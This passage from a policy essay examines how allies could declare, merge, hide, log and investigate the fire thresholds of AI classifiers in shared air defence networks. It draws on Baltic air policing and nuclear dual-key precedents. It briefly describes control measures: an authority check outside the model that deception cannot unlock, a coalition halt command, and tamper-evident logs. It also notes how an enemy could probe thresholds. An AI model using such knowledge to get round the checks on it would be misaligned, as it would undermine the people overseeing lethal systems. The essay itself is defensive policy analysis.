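| Time needed | 40 seconds | Almost none | Almost none |
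| Permitted use of shared data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A third of the entries are blank. None of the states has said what its partners may do with its data, although B's launcher fired using A's track. Just to fill in the form, the three governments would have to discuss this.

C would find the form hardest to complete. Self-defence depends on judging that a threat is imminent, and C would have to define imminence in terms a computer can check, such as heading, speed and time to impact. Its lawyers may resist, because a written definition could count against C later.

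Researchers have already written rules of engagement for software. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a set of rules for guarding a checkpoint, each with an identifier and a priority. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another prevents an operator's instructions from overriding the rules. The identifiers would help an investigator find the rule the software applied. But a language model has to interpret these rules, which are written as ordinary sentences, and one ally might treat a score of 0.90 as confirmation while another wanted 0.99. A declaration between allies should therefore use numbers and lists wherever it can.

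The confidence entry also needs a note on when the number is valid. Suppose B's engineers tested the classifier on a set of tracks, half of which were missiles, and 94% of the objects that scored 0.94 really were missiles. Early in a crisis, perhaps one object in a thousand is a missile. If nothing else changes, a score of 0.94 will be right only about 1.5% of the time, because there are so many more harmless objects to mislabel. A threshold that is reasonable during a heavy attack could therefore be reckless to use the day before, so each declaration should specify the alert level at which it applies and its expiry date.

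### Merging several declarations

To find the strictest combination, software would compare the declarations entry by entry.

- **Target class and area:** it keeps only what every state allows.
- **Confidence:** it takes the highest minimum.
- **Approval:** it requires every approval that any state demands.
- **Time:** it takes the longest approval time if officers work in parallel, or the total if they work in sequence.
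- **Shared data:** it uses each track only as the state that supplied it permits.

The system may fire only if the engagement passes every test. The merged rule can be stricter than what any one government asked for. If one ally allows automatic fire at 0.90 within 20 kilometres of a base, and another allows it at 0.98 within 100 kilometres, the merged rule requires 0.98 within 20 kilometres. If one permits automatic fire only at drones and the other only at ballistic missiles, the merged rule permits none.

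The allies must also decide whose declarations count. If all 32 NATO members had a say, a government with no forces nearby could stop a battery from defending itself. It would be more practical to count only the states that supply the radar, launcher or network for a particular engagement. A would still have a say, but a member that supplied nothing would not, even though a wider war would affect it too.

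Most of this work can happen days before a crisis. Planners could run the merging software on every pairing of radar and launcher to look for conflicts. For A's radar and B's launcher, it would show that A's approval takes 40 seconds but some objects would leave only 25 seconds to respond. An object flying at 250 metres a second covers 3.75 kilometres in the extra 15 seconds A needs, so moving a radar forward might solve the problem. A missile at 1,000 metres a second would cover 15 kilometres, so A might have to shorten its procedure instead. Because declarations would let planners find these conflicts in advance, they would be useful even to allies who rejected the strictest-rule default.

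### The three-state case under four rules

The network could resolve the conflict between A, B and C in several ways. In the table, the object again scores 0.94 with 25 seconds left.

| Rule | The neutral aircraft | A real missile in its place | Who gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher state's rule applies | B's launcher shoots it down | B's launcher engages it | B and the people its launcher protects | The aircraft's crew, and A and C if the war widens |
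| The most restrictive rule applies | It survives, because A's approval takes 40 seconds | It gets through unless another defence stops it | A, whose rule prevails | B's troops and anyone near the missile's target |
| The strict rule applies, with an agreed exception for self-defence | The launcher fires only if the object meets the exception's conditions | The same | A in most cases, and B in the emergencies they foresaw | B if a real threat fails the conditions, and everyone if a harmless aircraft meets them |
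| A bars automatic fire on its data | It survives unless another radar tracks it | It gets through unless another radar tracks it or an officer fires in time | A, which keeps its data out of automatic shots | B, especially where A has the only radar |

The result under the third rule depends on how the states write the exception. They might allow an automatic shot without A's approval if an object is heading for a defended site, leaves less than 40 seconds to respond, scores at least 0.98 and flies faster than 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The neutral aircraft would survive, because its score is too low and few crewed aircraft fly that fast. But most cruise missiles and attack drones also fly slower than that, so the exception would not help B against them. If the states dropped the speed condition and accepted a score of 0.90, the exception would cover nearly everything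 B's original rule covered, including the neutral aircraft.

The fourth rule removes the track from the launcher's automatic mode, but B's crew could still see it on their screens, and an officer could fire by hand within the 25 seconds. This would comply with the ban on automatic use but not with A's 40-second procedure. The shot might still be a mistake, but it would be clear who decided to fire.

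Out of 100 objects with this score, the launcher would fire at about 94 real threats and six harmless objects under B's rule, and at none under the strictest rule. If A barred its data and a second radar happened to track half of the objects, the launcher would fire at about 47 threats and three harmless objects. On these numbers, B's rule is better if missiles are arriving and the neighbours have no aircraft nearby, while A's is better if one of the six harmless objects could be an airliner or belong to a nuclear power. The third rule is probably the best compromise because it can distinguish between these situations, but it also requires the most negotiation.

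### Secret rules and an enemy who learns them

Governments may refuse to declare their thresholds, as some did with their caveats in Afghanistan. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that classified rules of engagement may reveal more about the operator's task than public policy does. The problem persists in air defence, where a senior NATO diplomat quoted by DroneXL (2026) described the allies' rules as a patchwork and wanted governments to consider whether their caveats "still make sense".

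Allies might be able to check their rules against one another without revealing them. Lin-Greenberg, in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a shared result while each keeps its own data secret. To add up three secret numbers, each of three states splits its number into three random parts, such as 10 into 4, 13 and −7, then keeps one part and gives one to each partner. Each state announces only the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. Lin-Greenberg suggests the technique for intelligence data such as satellite images, but more elaborate versions could compare thresholds and report only whether a shot would break an ally's rule.

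An ally that could submit test tracks could use yes-or-no answers to find a threshold between 0.50 and 0.99 in about six questions, by halving the range each time. An enemy could do the same more slowly with drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation quoted by Good Morning America, judged in September 2025 that Russian drones entering NATO airspace were probably meant to gauge the alliance's capabilities and reactions. Oktenli warns about such probing, but suggests in Global Security Review that allies could "publish" their profiles. Allies should share them on classified networks instead, because an enemy could read openly published profiles without having to probe.

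An enemy that knew about A's 40-second procedure would try to attack with 25 seconds' warning. A strict rule across the whole network would make this worse, because the same tactic would work against every launcher. An exception for objects that appear late would remove much of the enemy's advantage. The allies could also vary other settings at irregular intervals.

Neutral governments, by contrast, need to know how their aircraft can avoid being shot down. The allies could publish safe corridors, radio frequencies and transponder codes without disclosing a confidence threshold such as 0.90, which would be of little use to a neutral pilot.

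### When waiting costs lives

B might respond to a strict default by leaving the network and relying on its own radar. A's rule would then no longer restrain B, and B would have less information to help it recognise a neutral aircraft. A therefore has a reason to offer something in return, such as letting allies use its tracks automatically if they share their test results and accept a common exception. B has a reason to accept if leaving would shrink the area its launcher can cover.

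Delay is a more serious objection. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI model that checks whether the system has authority to act. An enemy could not unlock the weapon just by deceiving the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation did not arrive. Depending on the stakes and its confidence in its data, the system could act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

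Aborting by default works well for a strike on a building, because the staff can usually try again later. In air defence, however, aborting may let a missile land, which is as irreversible as shooting down an aircraft. The default should depend on what happens if the system does nothing, and allies may want different defaults for strikes and interceptions.

Governments can avoid some of the delay by giving commanders advance authority to act, known as pre-delegation, as Lin-Greenberg recommends. He says commanders also need guidance on whether to treat a rival's autonomous systems differently from its crewed ones, and warns that advance authority gives rivals more opportunities to deceive. A forged report may need to fool only one junior officer if no superior has to approve the shot.

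NATO recently widened such delegation in the Baltic. Allied fighters have guarded Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have no fighters of their own, since 2004, and they first opened fire in 2026. According to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, a Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. That July the allies agreed to turn the patrol into an air defence mission. The Straits Times' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence* (Reuters) reports that pilots may now destroy "objects that pose a threat". European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) explains that they no longer need political consultations before shooting down a drone.

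Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, described the steps before a pilot fires in remarks relayed by Radio Free Europe's Armenian service. The command centre gives the instruction, radar identifies the object, and then the pilot identifies it too. Once they have confirmed that they can prevent or minimise damage, the pilot can fire without further restriction. The new arrangement took effect in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). In September, Italian fighters shot down a drone, probably Russian, over Lithuania.

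Several countries take part in such an engagement, but the chain of authority is fairly clear. NATO says its supreme commander is responsible for the conduct of air defence, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that the alliance's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, now decides whether to fire. The change may be smaller than announced, because Grosswald reports that NATO's command had already made that decision in both spring shootings. Governments may still restrict how their own jets are used, and Pevkur declined to give details of the new powers.

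The Baltic arrangement gives authority to people, and the pilot's own identification of the target is an important part of it. B's launcher has no pilot to look at the target, so an equivalent delegation to software should probably be narrower. It might cover only uncrewed objects in a mapped area for 12 hours, with a limit of four shots before an officer must renew it. If each shot had an independent 6% risk of hitting the wrong object, the chance of at least one mistake would be 22% over four shots and 92% over 40. The four-shot limit would be dangerous during a mass attack unless an officer was ready to renew the delegation at once.

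In Global Security Review, Oktenli also proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it. The procedure would hardly have helped within the 25 seconds, but it could prevent a second mistaken shot while officials investigated the first. The allies would have to protect the halt command, because an enemy who could forge it might switch off every launcher on the network.

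### The nuclear precedent

NATO has shared control over weapons before. Between 1959 and 1963, British crews operated American Thor nuclear missiles in England under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could carry out a nuclear strike with the missiles on its own. Today the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe that allied aircraft would carry in a war. NATO says such a mission would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.

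During the Cold War, some European armies operated Nike Hercules air defence missiles while American detachments kept custody of the missiles' nuclear warheads. Firing a nuclear-armed missile therefore required both the European crew and the Americans.

A radar network could use a digital second key. A's tracks would arrive with a lock that prevented automatic fire, and B's launcher would need a code from A to remove it. A could send the code for a single track, or issue it in advance for objects that met certain conditions. The second method would preserve A's consent without using any of the 25 seconds.

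NATO's Athens Guidelines of 1962 linked consultation on nuclear weapons to time and circumstances. Allies might have almost no time to consult after a clear Soviet nuclear attack, but would probably have some after a large conventional attack. Allies could likewise make human approval of air defence shots depend on the time available. Oktenli proposes adding an annex to the consultation guidelines that the United States and Japan issued in 2024. It would cover how the allies would report, review and, if necessary, walk back engagements by autonomous systems.

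The comparison with dual-key nuclear weapons fails in important respects. Without the second key, a nuclear weapon stays where it is, but without A's code, a missile may hit B's base. An air defence crew may also face 40 tracks in a few minutes, whereas officials might have to consider nuclear use once in a war. A physical lock can secure a warhead, but it can't stop B from keeping copies of radar data that A has already sent. Even the nuclear powers relaxed their controls when time was short. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use atomic weapons to defend American airspace.

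Dual keys divided control between the country that owned the warhead and the country that operated the missile or aircraft. The other allies had no key to withhold, though they would have shared the consequences if a nuclear exchange had followed.

### What a log must record

Oktenli's third proposal requires the system to log the threshold it applied. Investigators would also need to know where the threshold came from and what happened around the time it was applied. The table lists the minimum information they would need in the three-state case.

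| Record | What it would contain | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | A's track number and raw radar measurements | Whether an error was present before the data left A |
| Model version | An exact copy of B's classifier and all the scores it gave | Whether they can reproduce the 0.94 |
| Settings | The 0.90 threshold, the approved area, C's configuration and the last person to change each | Whose rule the system applied |
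| Human inputs | What each operator saw and pressed | Whether anyone approved the shot or tried to stop it |
| Time | A common clock for all three networks | The order in which these things happened |

The common clock is easy to overlook. If A's clock ran five seconds ahead of B's, investigators might not be able to tell whether an order to hold fire came before or after the launch.

With the raw data and the exact software, engineers could replay the engagement and change one element at a time. If the launcher held fire when the threshold was raised to 0.95, B's choice of 0.90 made a difference. If the classifier scored the same aircraft at 0.60 using another radar's data, the quality of A's track also mattered. Both could be true, so a replay can identify causes but can't determine how to divide the blame.

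The War on the Rocks commentary on targeting software argues that AI systems must remain auditable because armed forces learn by reconstructing how mistakes happened. It cites an American review of a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A classifier cannot explain its assumptions to an interviewer. Engineers can partly make up for this by rerunning it with altered data, but only if someone has kept the version that was in use.

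The log should also record when the system held fire. If the classifier had scored three airliners at 0.89 the week before, nobody would have been hurt, but B could have seen from the log that the next one might score 0.90.

No state should keep the only copy of a log, as the Dutch ministry's mislaid video of Hawija showed. Within minutes of an engagement, each state could send its partners a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the partners could detect tampering without having seen the contents. The fingerprint cannot restore a deleted log, so an independent custodian should also hold an encrypted copy. NATO's operational headquarters would be a poor custodian if its officers had configured the network.

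### Investigating, testing and rehearsing together

The states should agree on a joint investigation before they need one. Its first report, due within days, could cover only whose missile hit the aircraft, whose threshold applied and whether anyone had approved the shot. Explaining the classifier's error could take months, as the Tornado inquiry did. NATO's existing standard for safety investigations of aircraft and missile accidents involving several members could provide a model. The agreement would also have to cover access to logs and witnesses, and whether the country that lost the aircraft could send an observer. Its government would probably trust the findings more if its own expert had seen the evidence.

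Investigators of civil air accidents normally keep their work separate from prosecutions so that people will speak openly. The allies could do the same, but they would then need a second process to decide who should face punishment, because otherwise the safety report might become a way to avoid accountability.

Sharing test results would help allies before an accident. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes an Australian commander who must take responsibility for an AI system's target recommendations without having built the system. An ally's targeting standard cannot relieve the commander of that responsibility, since the commander "answers to a different authority". Detailed test results would at least give the commander grounds for trusting or rejecting the recommendations.

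The number of tests matters as much as the result. If B's classifier mislabelled none of 300 neutral aircraft, A could be about 95% confident that the true error rate for such aircraft was below 1%. For the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, B would need about 3,000 tests without an error. The tests would have to resemble real operations, and B might need to repeat them after retraining the classifier.

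B may not want to share its classifier, and A may not want to share the raw radar data needed to test it. Secure multiparty computation may be more useful here than for comparing thresholds, because peacetime tests don't need to run quickly. It would run B's classifier on A's data without revealing either state's secrets to the other, and would output only the error counts.

Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements that set out each ally's responsibilities, and common standards for labelling, storing and protecting data. He cites the 1946 signals intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States, which had a detailed technical appendix and committed them to share raw material continuously and without request. Less close allies could start with something narrower. When the United States and Singapore agreed to cooperate on AI in 2019, they limited the work to humanitarian assistance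 and disaster relief. A, B and C might begin by sharing only their test results for neutral aircraft.

Formal agreements work better when allies have the equipment to carry them out. In Afghanistan, the allies' separate computer networks could barely communicate until NATO both negotiated intelligence-sharing agreements and built a common network. Lin-Greenberg also wants alliances to train more AI experts and include AI in war games, so that officials can practise with it before a crisis.

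Allies could use their existing exercises to rehearse conflicts between national rules. Chomsky's *NATO Allied Air Command leads counter-drone training over Baltics* describes an exercise on 27 May 2026 with Romanian and Portuguese fighters, Lithuanian and Spanish air defence units and a Romanian Patriot system. In a similar exercise, the organisers could introduce a track that one country's rule allowed a launcher to engage and another's did not. They would check whether the launcher applied the agreed rule, whether its crew could see which country's restriction had stopped it, and whether an ally's officer could halt it. If the three networks' clocks differed by five seconds, the staffs would discover this from the logs of a training exercise rather than a real engagement.
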